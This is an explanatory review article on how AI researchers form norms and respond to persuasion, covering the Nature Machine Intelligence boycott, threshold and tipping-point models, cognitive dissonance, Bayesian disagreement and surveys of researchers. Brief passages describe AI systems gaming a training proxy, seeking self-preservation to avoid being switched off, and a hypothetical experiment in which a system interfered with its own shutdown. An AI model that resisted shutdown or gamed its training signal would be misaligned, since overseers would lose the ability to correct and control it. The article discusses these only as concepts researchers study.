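# How AI researchers form norms and respond to persuasion

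## The question and the basic concepts

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) share expectations about what to study, what to publish, which risks to take seriously and what to refuse to build. Some of these expectations become norms, which are informal rules that a group follows without a law requiring it. Philosophers and social psychologists have long studied how such rules arise. A smaller body of work examines what AI researchers believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and how they react to attempts to change their minds. People who want AI to be safe and useful to society need to know whether researchers will go along with them, and why.

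In 2018, for example, AI researchers boycotted *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature planned to launch the following January. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, posted a statement whose signatories promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. They said that adopting it as the field's outlet of record would be "a retrograde step", according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). By 15 May about 3,000 people had signed, most of them academic computer scientists, according to a *Science* report excerpted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).

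The signatories had something to lose, since a paper in a journal with Nature's name on it can help a career. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported that part of the anger concerned publishers who use prestigious brands to enter new disciplines. But the signatories could also point to a settled practice, as virtually all the major machine-learning outlets charged neither readers nor authors, according to the statement as Gizmodo quoted it.

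### What a norm is

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says that a norm exists when enough members of a group know of a rule of behaviour and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe most others follow it and think they should. She calls the belief about what others do an empirical expectation. The belief about what others think one ought to do is a normative expectation, which is a second-order belief because it concerns what other people believe.

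The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses an example from game theory to show why both expectations are needed, and the journal dispute fits it well. Suppose each researcher would most like to publish in the prestigious journal while everyone else keeps the free outlets running. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one researcher, first without a norm and then with one.

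| What the researcher does | What the others do | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with free outlets | Stay | Second | Best |
| Stays with free outlets | Move to the journal | Worst | Worst |
| Moves to the journal | Stay | Best | Third |
| Moves to the journal | Move to the journal | Third | Second |

Without a norm, each researcher does better by moving, whatever the others do, so everyone moves and ends up with an outcome they all rank below the one they started from. With a norm, each researcher does best by doing what the others do. Two outcomes are then stable, everyone staying and everyone moving, and which one occurs depends on what researchers believe about their colleagues. People also differ in how many others they need to see following the norm before they follow it too, and each person's choice depends on whether she believes the number has reached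 her threshold. A public list of 3,000 names helps because it gives every reader evidence for both expectations, that many colleagues intend to stay away and that they think others should.

We cannot tell from the list why any one person signed. Some signatories may have hated paywalls so much that they would have refused even if all their colleagues had published in the new journal. That would make their refusal a personal conviction. Bicchieri's test is to ask whether someone would go on doing something if they found out that the others had stopped. She applies it to telling the truth in a world of liars, and it works for journals too.

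Bicchieri holds that breaking a norm can bring informal sanctions, from gossip to open censure to ostracism, but that a group may keep a norm nobody enforces. Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, find much of her account compatible with their own but think it too narrow. In their view, a person who has really acquired a norm wants to follow it for its own sake and feels an urge to punish those who break it, so reward and punishment are part of what a norm is. If Kelly and Davis are right, some researchers would keep following a norm long after their colleagues had given it up, whereas on Bicchieri's account they would drop it once they noticed that their colleagues had.

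The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a rival definition to the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues, who say a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group holds the attitude behind the rule and a significant proportion knows this. Bicchieri requires only that people think the attitude is widely held. Her definition is more useful for studying scientists because it allows for rules based on beliefs about colleagues that may be wrong.

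Other things besides a norm can produce the same behaviour. Take a scientist who referees papers for a conference and never pastes a manuscript into a chatbot. She may believe that doing so would betray the authors' confidence. Even if all her colleagues agree, this is only a shared opinion if nobody's conduct depends on what the others do or think. (Bicchieri imagines a society where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet it is common and tolerated.) Or she may always have read manuscripts on paper out of habit, much as people brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to. Or she may obey a rule that the conference enforces because she is afraid of getting caught. A norm explains her conduct only if she refrains because she thinks other referees refrain and would disapprove of her if she did not.

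The fear of getting caught is realistic. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, bans referees from uploading papers to chatbots. In 2026 its organisers hid text in the papers to expose machine-written reviews, as The Scientist reported in *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). A similar effort at ICML, another large conference, caught hundreds of referees misusing language models. ICML relies on thousands of referees, so most may well have followed the rule. We can't tell from the number of offenders whether the others followed it out of fear, conviction or regard for their colleagues.

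### Persuasion, compliance and commitment

Persuasion changes what a person believes, while compliance changes only what the person does. A referee who stops using a chatbot because a conference hides text in papers to detect it has complied, and may use one again at a conference that doesn't check. If she comes to believe that uploading a paper breaches confidentiality, she has been persuaded, and will probably avoid it at both conferences.

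A commitment is a position someone has taken, in public or through past work, that makes it harder for them to change later. Everyone who signed the journal statement made one. A signatory who later wanted to publish in *Nature Machine Intelligence* would have had to explain the reversal, even if their opinion of subscription journals had changed. So a person's belief can change while their public position stays the same, and an observer who sees only the position will miss the change.

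People act against their beliefs more often than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the evidence cites Richard LaPiere, who reported in 1934 that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States but that the behaviour he witnessed was tolerant. It also cites a 1969 study in which Warner and DeFleur found that discrimination depended mainly on what people thought society expected of them, and less on what they personally thought right. Both studies concern racial prejudice among Americans, and scientists may differ. But if the pattern holds for them, a campaign could win every private argument without changing how they behave. Kelly and Davis similarly conclude from Bicchieri's theory that correcting people's facts or changing their private preferences is unlikely to shift a norm on its own. A successful campaign has to change what people believe about the beliefs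 of their *reference network*, the group whose conduct and opinions they take into account.

### Baum's call for a social psychology of AI research

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, brought these questions to AI in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017). He described a field that focused on making AI more capable and gave little thought to the effects on society. Technical work on safer designs would not be enough, he argued, because someone also had to get developers to choose those designs. He called for research on the social psychology of AI research communities and divided the ways of influencing developers into two kinds.

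Extrinsic measures are constraints or incentives imposed on AI researchers whether or not they want them. A constraint requires or forbids certain designs, while an incentive makes them more or less attractive. Extrinsic measures are usually government regulations or institutional policies. They are generally based on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose badly, so they require ways to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures make AI researchers want to pursue beneficial designs. Baum thought that earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic measures and that intrinsic measures were at least as important.

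One of Baum's reasons is that people react to every extrinsic measure imposed on them, and their reaction can determine whether it works. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed although the authorities rarely enforce them. In Bicchieri's terms, neighbours' expectations of each other probably support the law. By contrast, a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead to *more* flag burning by turning it into a protest against censorship. Baum presents this second example only as something people sometimes believe, and the United States has never adopted such an amendment, so it isn't evidence that a measure has backfired.

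A dispute over the NeurIPS conference in March 2026 fits Baum's warning fairly well, because a legal constraint conflicted with an expectation of openness and provoked a revolt. The conference announced in its handbook that it could not accept submissions from people or institutions on a United States sanctions list, or from anyone affiliated with them. The China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or volunteer, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. Other Chinese societies joined the boycott. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (Global Times, 2026) reports that within days the organisers apologised, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and clarified the policy. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and is not neutral in the dispute. It is harder to know how many individual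 researchers shared the anger, since the pressure came from professional bodies that control venue lists and travel money, which are also extrinsic measures.

The concealed text at NeurIPS produced a milder version of the same thing. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He had at first rejected a paper because he wrongly thought its authors had planted the text. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort, defends the method as workable. They could both be right, since a measure can catch offenders and also alienate honest people.

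Baum also describes dedicated intrinsic measures, whose whole purpose is to change what developers want:

- cultivating norms, so that researchers think they should pursue beneficial AI;
- choosing respected messengers to whom developers will listen;
- framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to them;
- attaching a stigma to AI that is not beneficial.

The journal boycott had at least the second of these, since Dietterich was a former executive editor of *Machine Learning*, an established journal in the field. Stigma fits awkwardly on the list because it is a penalty imposed by other people, which makes it an extrinsic measure even when it also helps a norm take hold.

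A later paper, Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), defends norms more fully than the other three. Baum argues that persuading many researchers together, by making concern for society normal, will often be more effective than persuading them one at a time. He also expects such norms to last, and compares them with norms against slavery and racism. He acknowledges that his argument assumes researchers who try to benefit society generally succeed, and he considers this assumption reasonable.

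Neither paper contains much evidence about AI researchers. Baum drew mainly on other fields, such as environmental protection, because little research existed on how to promote beneficial AI. An AI researcher asked to drop a line of work may be giving up a career, which is far more than a household gives up when asked to save water. The 2017 proposals are therefore best treated as hypotheses.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

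Different studies use "AI researchers" to mean at least three different groups, though one person can belong to all three. Conference authors publish at venues such as NeurIPS and ICML. They are easy to survey because their names are public, and they include students, professors and company employees who work on everything from medical images to pure theory. Frontier-lab staff work for the companies that train the most capable AI models. There are far fewer of them, their decisions directly affect those models, and their employers may restrict what they can publish or say. Safety and ethics specialists study how AI could do harm, and they usually chose this work because they were already concerned about that.

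Even the specialists disagree about which harms matter most. Some work on AI existential safety, the effort to keep AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* is a history of that work. Other specialists care most about harm that existing systems already do. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that talk of an existential threat distracted from discrimination by these systems. Baum calls the two factions futurists and presentists, but would rather distinguish people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest from those who pursue it for society's benefit.

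A study's results depend on which researchers it samples. If most of them are safety specialists, they will say that the long-term dangers of AI deserve attention, largely because of how the sample was chosen. Baum wrote that most AI researchers worked on near-term systems and regarded the distant future as too speculative for science. He cites the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who said his colleagues avoided work on advanced AI for fear of "losing our respectability". Baum relied on reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, and his account is now eight years old. Frontier labs now hire people to build the kind of systems that Nilsson's colleagues avoided.

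Norms also vary by group, because each group has its own reference network. A promise to avoid a subscription journal matters a great deal to an academic whose career depends on publishing, but it hardly constrains an engineer whose employer keeps results secret. Motherboard's *AI Researchers Are Boycotting Nature's New Machine Intelligence Journal* reports that employees of Google, Facebook and IBM were among the signatories, so the norm extended to companies, at least those where people published.

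### Two ideas that studies often ask about

Many studies of researchers' opinions cover the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Designers usually have to train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as human ratings of its answers, and the system can learn to score well on it while doing something the designers never wanted.

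Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would each have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither can reach its goal once it stops running.

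## Theories of how norms form and why people hold to their positions

Several theories explain how a rule of conduct can spread from a few people, such as the first researchers to sign the *Nature Machine Intelligence* boycott, to a whole group, and how it can last after most members have stopped believing in it. Other theories address why a person keeps a position when colleagues argue against it or new evidence comes in. Sociologists, economists, political scientists and psychologists developed these theories, and almost none of the evidence for them comes from studies of AI researchers.

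### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two actions, such as striking or working, where the costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she does. Its main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

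Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, the person with threshold 2 then sees two, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the window would still break, but the riot would end there because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. A newspaper would probably describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

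The same arithmetic works for any set of thresholds. If F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then the share at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd, this happens as soon as 1% have joined, because only 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower.

Sudden jumps also occur with more natural distributions. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, no more than about six people join. Just above that figure nearly everyone does, even though the average willingness to join is the same, because there are now enough people with very low thresholds to set off the rest.

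If each researcher signs a petition only once enough others have, one petition could end with a dozen names and another with thousands, even if their audiences were equally sympathetic. A failed petition would then be poor evidence that the field rejects its aims. Chance also affects the outcome. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot, meaning the share of the crowd that must already be rioting, are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of such crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts, and in another 14% one person riots alone.

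People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, he would normally stay out. But he knows 20 of these people, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. With that weighting, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, which is more than half, so he joins. For a researcher, the friends might be her co-authors or the people in her lab.

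Nobody can reliably measure a person's threshold before that person acts. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried to get round this using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. In 18 villages, Dozier inferred each woman's threshold from how many others had adopted before her, and worked out how thresholds varied with the women's characteristics. He then predicted adoption in the other five villages. His model did far better than standard statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. However, he could not have measured some of those characteristics before the period began, so this was partly prediction after the fact.

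### How large a minority has to be

Some campaigns begin with a group of people who refuse to give way whatever everyone else does. Mathematical models and observations of real organisations produced estimates that such a minority must make up between 10% and 40% of the population to overturn an established convention. Nobody could vary the size of the minority in real organisations to test its effect. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created small online communities in which they could vary it.

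Researchers assigned 194 people to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of the same face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw any choices except their own and their partner's. Even so, every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then sent in confederates who kept using a different one.

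In five of the groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the population (21% at most), and in all five they failed. A few people took up the new name but later went back to the old one, and by the last round only 6% of ordinary participants, on average, were using it. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and each time most of the ordinary participants switched. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

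Centola and colleagues assume that people remember roughly their last dozen encounters and choose whichever name would have worked best in them. This helps explain how 25% of a group can change the name the other 75% use. If 15% of encounters involve the new name, the chance that most of someone's last twelve did is less than one in a thousand. At 25%, it is about one in seventy. That is still small, but everyone who switches makes the new name more common for the next person, and the confederates never switch back. The memory rule correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices.

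A quarter of a profession can't necessarily change its norms in the same way. Centola and colleagues say that they don't expect 25% to be a universal figure, and that people outside the laboratory may be emotionally attached to how they do things. Their model suggests that such attachments would raise the required share only slightly, but they did not test this on people. The participants also didn't think that others *ought* to use a particular name. In Bicchieri's terms, they had empirical expectations but not normative ones, so the confederates overturned a convention rather than a norm.

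The confederates also had two advantages over real dissenters. They risked nothing by holding out, whereas a researcher who defies her field for years may lose funding or a job. They also met the other participants at random. If a quarter of conference authors held a new view but talked mostly to each other, the other authors would rarely encounter it.

### Norms that outlive their support

A group may also keep following a rule that most of its members dislike. Granovetter describes delinquent boys whom the sociologist David Matza interviewed. Most did not think it was right to break the law and did not particularly want to. But none could say so without losing status, so when others set out to steal a car, each went along. Granovetter uses this example to show that thresholds differ from norms, since a person can have a low threshold for doing something he thinks is wrong.

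The boys also illustrate pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. Take 100 researchers who once agreed that worrying about catastrophes caused by AI was unscientific. Suppose that 70 of them have since changed their minds, and that each of the 70 would say so if she believed that at least 20 colleagues agreed with her. Nobody has spoken yet, so each thinks she is alone and keeps quiet, which helps convince the other 69 that the old view still prevails. The norm could survive like this for years. An anonymous survey might be enough to end it, which is one reason to measure what researchers believe about their colleagues.

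The economist Timur Kuran examined how people create such illusions in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In his account, people who speak in public care about the outcome, their reputation and being true to themselves. One person's statement seldom changes the outcome, so people often protect their reputation unless they find pretending very unpleasant. Kuran applied the idea to the East European revolutions of 1989, which surprised even many of the governments' opponents. Citizens had hidden their discontent from one another as well as from the police, and when some showed it, others quickly followed.

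Kuran thinks that people hide what they know as well as what they want. If researchers who doubt a norm never explain why, the arguments against it disappear from discussion, and students who hear only the arguments for it may come to believe in it sincerely. An anonymous survey would then find real support for the norm.

Preference falsification can occur even when people know what their colleagues think. The employees of a company may all know that everyone dislikes its publication policy and still praise it, because their employer can dismiss them. They would learn nothing new from a survey, and would need protection from punishment before they criticized the policy. So a reformer has to find out whether people are silent because they misjudge their colleagues' views or because they would be punished for speaking.

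The theory is also easy to abuse. Anyone whose cause lacks public support can say that people secretly agree with it, and the lack of visible agreement will seem to fit the theory. Evidence of hidden agreement has to come from settings where people can speak without consequences.

### Merton's norms of science and the norm life cycle

Any new norm for AI research has to compete with the ones scientists already have. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four, which he inferred from scientists' writings and from their indignation when someone broke the rules. Scientists should share their findings (which he called communism), judge a claim without regard to who made it (universalism), put knowledge before personal gain (disinterestedness), and examine the evidence before they believe anything (organised scepticism). The signatories of the journal boycott were defending the first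 norm, which researchers would have to break if they agreed to withhold dangerous results.

Scientists do not always live by the ideals Merton described. The sociologist Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied Apollo moon rocks and found that they also saw value in secrecy and in stubborn attachment to one's own hypothesis. Many thought that a scientist who gave up an idea at the first objection would never make progress. If AI researchers feel the same way, their colleagues may expect them to hold to their positions.

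The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how new norms take hold among states. People they call norm entrepreneurs, such as the campaigners behind the Red Cross, first persuade some governments. If enough of these adopt the norm, other governments join in a cascade, largely because they care about their standing. Eventually officials take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Many norms never reach the cascade stage.

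Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. This is close to Centola's quarter, but probably by coincidence, because their figure is a share of governments that have accepted a norm and his is a share of people who refuse to compromise. Finnemore and Sikkink also argued that some states matter more than others. A treaty against landmines needs support from the countries that make landmines, and support from countries that never had any matters much less. Likewise, a promise by every academic not to train the largest AI models would achieve little if the frontier labs rejected it.

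### Cognitive dissonance and commitment

A researcher may resist a new norm because it conflicts with things she has already said or done. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent beliefs or to act against their beliefs. He called this discomfort cognitive dissonance and argued that people try to reduce it, sometimes by changing a belief to fit what they have done. If Festinger is right, spending ten years building a system may make a researcher more confident that it is safe.

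Deutsch and Gerard had tested the effect of commitment two years earlier in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, using 101 psychology students at New York University. Each student went through two series of 18 trials. On each trial, the student had to say which of three lines matched another line in length, which was easy. In the face-to-face version, three people working for the experimenters also gave their answers aloud, and on 12 of the 18 trials in each series all three gave the same wrong answer.

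Students who had made no commitment gave the group's wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Others wrote down their own answers before hearing anyone else's. Some of them threw the sheet away afterwards, while others signed it and handed it in. Their averages were 1.67 and 2.52, which Deutsch and Gerard considered essentially the same. In a further version, students sat behind partitions and wrote their answers on an erasable pad that nobody else would see. This also reduced errors, though by less than signing did. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with throwaway sheets had treated the sheets as a public record.

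People may follow a group to meet others' expectations, or because others' answers are evidence about what is true. To isolate the pressure of expectations, Deutsch and Gerard told some students that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Students in these groups made 12.47 errors on average, compared with 5.92 among students without a shared goal. The shared goal made students more willing to repeat a wrong answer, even though errors hurt their group's chances of winning. Something similar could happen in an AI company where everyone wants the next model to succeed.

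The students in this experiment who wrote down their answers were right, and commitment helped them resist a group that was wrong. A scientist who publicly predicts a danger and then faces ridicule might benefit from the same effect. The experiment didn't test whether commitment would also have made the students stick to a wrong answer, so we shouldn't conclude from it that commitment makes people ignore evidence.

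Later psychologists relied heavily on another kind of experiment, in which someone is induced to argue for a position she rejects. In the best-known early version, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another person that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the task more favourably than those who received $20. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, while a person who lied for $1 has to find another way to make sense of what she did. Most later studies varied how much choice people felt they had, instead of how much they were paid. If Festinger was right, people who feel they chose to write an essay against their own opinion should change that opinion more than people who were told to write it.

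Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, who had found a huge effect with only ten students per condition. At most of the universities, experimenters asked some students to write arguments for raising tuition fees. They reminded half of these students that they were free to refuse and simply told the other half to begin. A third group wrote about other policies that a university committee might examine. All the students then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

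| Condition | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote on other topics, reminded of free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students noticed whether they had a choice, but having one made no detectable difference to their opinions. Those who had argued for the policy moved about half a point further in its favour than those who had written about something else, but still opposed it.

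It isn't clear that dissonance caused this small shift. Students who argued for the fee increase reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other topics, as Festinger would expect. But among students who had freely agreed to argue for it, those who felt the most discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out that students had instead persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

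Critics replied that the students without a choice had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that nine earlier studies had reported an even stronger sense of freedom among such students and had still found the expected effect. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type. None had more than 70 people per condition and most had far fewer, so many of the large effects in the textbooks may be flukes. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested only one of the methods psychologists use to study it.

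An employee whose company asks her to defend its safety policy might therefore come to like the policy slightly better, whether or not she volunteered. But this evidence falls well short of showing that taking a public position makes it hard to change one's mind, because the students spent at most five minutes on their arguments and had no reputation at stake. A researcher with a named method and twenty years of papers has far more to lose by changing her mind, and experimenters can't assign people to that situation.

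### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A field can also resist new ideas because its leaders keep their positions and newcomers stay away. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined this idea using the subfields of 452 eminent academic life scientists who died prematurely. Premature deaths are useful to study because they usually have nothing to do with the state of the field, whereas a scientist might retire because her field is in decline.

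After the deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published far fewer articles in these subfields, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. The additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not previously worked in the subfield. In the published version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) add that these newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research. They conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

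The study doesn't measure what anyone believed, so it can't show that the stars refused to accept the truth, as Planck's remark suggests old scientists do. They may have been open-minded. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers also kept newcomers out, and that outsiders entered only those subfields where they met less hostility. The average rise of 8.6% is also modest. It suggests that a leader's presence delays some good work, but not that a field can't advance until its leaders die.

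Senior academics in AI may have less of this power, because someone with an unorthodox idea can pursue it at a company, where academic referees cannot stop her. She may then depend on whoever controls the company's computers.

### Disagreement between people with different priors

Two researchers can also keep disagreeing strongly without either being stubborn. Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence should multiply her odds on a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Her *prior* is the probability she gave the claim before seeing the evidence.

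Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that the next generation of AI systems will tend to resist being switched off, and Ben thinks there is a 1% chance. An experiment then finds that a system interfered with its own shutdown. Both agree that this result is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%, and Ben's rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between their estimates grew from 49 percentage points to 82.

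| | Before | After one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Ben | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

Two more independent results of the same strength would bring their estimates close together, as the table shows. The disagreement will last only if they also differ about something else, usually how far to trust the evidence. Ben may think that the experimenters kept adjusting their instructions until the system misbehaved, and would have found the same thing even if the claim were false. For him the likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 1% however many such experiments he sees, and only a different kind of experiment could change his mind.

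The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. If they still disagree at that point, they must have started from different priors. The theorem doesn't determine which prior is better.

People can use this account to justify almost any belief, however obstinate, by finding a suitable prior and reading of the evidence. Dissonance might also explain where the prior came from, since Ben could have arrived at his 1% because he spent his career building such systems. The account is easier to test if people state their estimates before an experiment, along with the results that would change them.

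### What the theories predict for AI researchers

The theories have different consequences for AI researchers, although the evidence behind them comes almost entirely from other people.

| Theory | What one would expect to see among AI researchers | Main evidence described above |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Signatures come in bursts, and petitions with similar private support end with very different totals | Korean villagers |
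| Committed minorities | A small persistent group wins few lasting converts, but a slightly larger one changes practice quickly | Online participants naming faces |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Researchers underestimate how many colleagues share their view, and act differently once they learn the true number | Interviews with delinquent boys |
| Preference falsification | People say different things anonymously and under their own names, and speak more freely after leaving an employer | Citizens of East European states |
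| Merton's norms | Requests to keep results secret meet more resistance than equally costly requests that allow sharing | Scientists' writings |
| Norm life cycle | Early adopters argue for a rule, later ones point to their peers, and eventually nobody discusses it | States |
| Dissonance and commitment | People who have taken a public position move less on new evidence than colleagues who held the same view privately | University students |
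| Barriers around leading scientists | Outsiders bring in new ideas after a dominant figure leaves | Life scientists |
| Different priors | People who agree on the strength of the evidence move in the same direction, whether or not they have spoken publicly | None, since it is a result in probability theory |

Several of these theories can explain the same behaviour. A well-known researcher who has dismissed a risk for ten years may have a low prior, feel bound by his earlier statements, or fear what his colleagues would say. He might admit the fear in an anonymous interview, but the interview wouldn't easily separate commitment from a low prior, because people who speak out usually held strong views to begin with. To separate them, an experimenter could ask researchers privately for their estimates of the risk, have a randomly chosen half state theirs in public, and then show everyone the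 same new evidence. If those who went public changed their estimates less than colleagues who had started from the same estimate, commitment would be the better explanation. Open letters can't provide this comparison because people choose whether to sign, but the dates of the signatures can show whether they arrived in the bursts that Granovetter's model predicts.

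## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

Surveys are the most direct way to find out whether AI researchers hold the views that others attribute to them. Several teams have emailed thousands of people who publish on AI and asked when machines will outperform humans, how dangerous that could be, and what researchers should refuse to do. Most recipients don't respond, and those who do give very different answers to questions that seem to mean the same thing. Even so, the answers can rule out some claims, such as that nobody who works on AI worries about a catastrophe.

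### Weapons, openness and safety research

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors from September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. The answers are dated, since they predate ChatGPT by three years. But Zhang and colleagues asked directly about conduct, whereas later surveys mostly concern forecasts.

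Of those who answered, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on logistics algorithms for the military. Few respondents therefore objected strongly to military work as such. Those who did research in the United States had little trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest, rating it 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

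If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Saying this in a questionnaire carries no risk. People often behave differently from what their stated attitudes suggest, as LaPiere found on his travels in the 1930s, and some of the 31% would presumably weigh their finances before acting.

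Most respondents supported sharing every aspect of research, but far more thought sharing should be mandatory for some aspects than for others. While 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought that they must always share the trained model. A majority (59%) supported review before publication for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". Researchers seem to apply Merton's norm of sharing more to ideas than to the systems built from them, so they would probably resist a rule against releasing dangerous models less than a rule against publishing dangerous methods.

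Zhang and colleagues measured researchers' personal opinions, not what researchers expect of one another, so none of these percentages shows that a norm exists. A researcher could strongly oppose autonomous weapons, assume that she is in a small minority, and say nothing when a colleague takes a weapons contract. If all 58% behaved like this, most researchers would strongly oppose autonomous weapons, but there would be no norm against working on them. A survey meant to find norms would also have to ask researchers about their colleagues.

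### Forecasts of advanced AI and its dangers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first two, her team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 it added four other venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023.

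The team collected the fourth round of answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

In every round, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated this for every *occupation*. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

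| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast for tasks hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Individual answers vary so widely that most of them must be badly wrong, and Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. This inaccuracy matters less for studying norms, because people act on their beliefs whether or not they are accurate.

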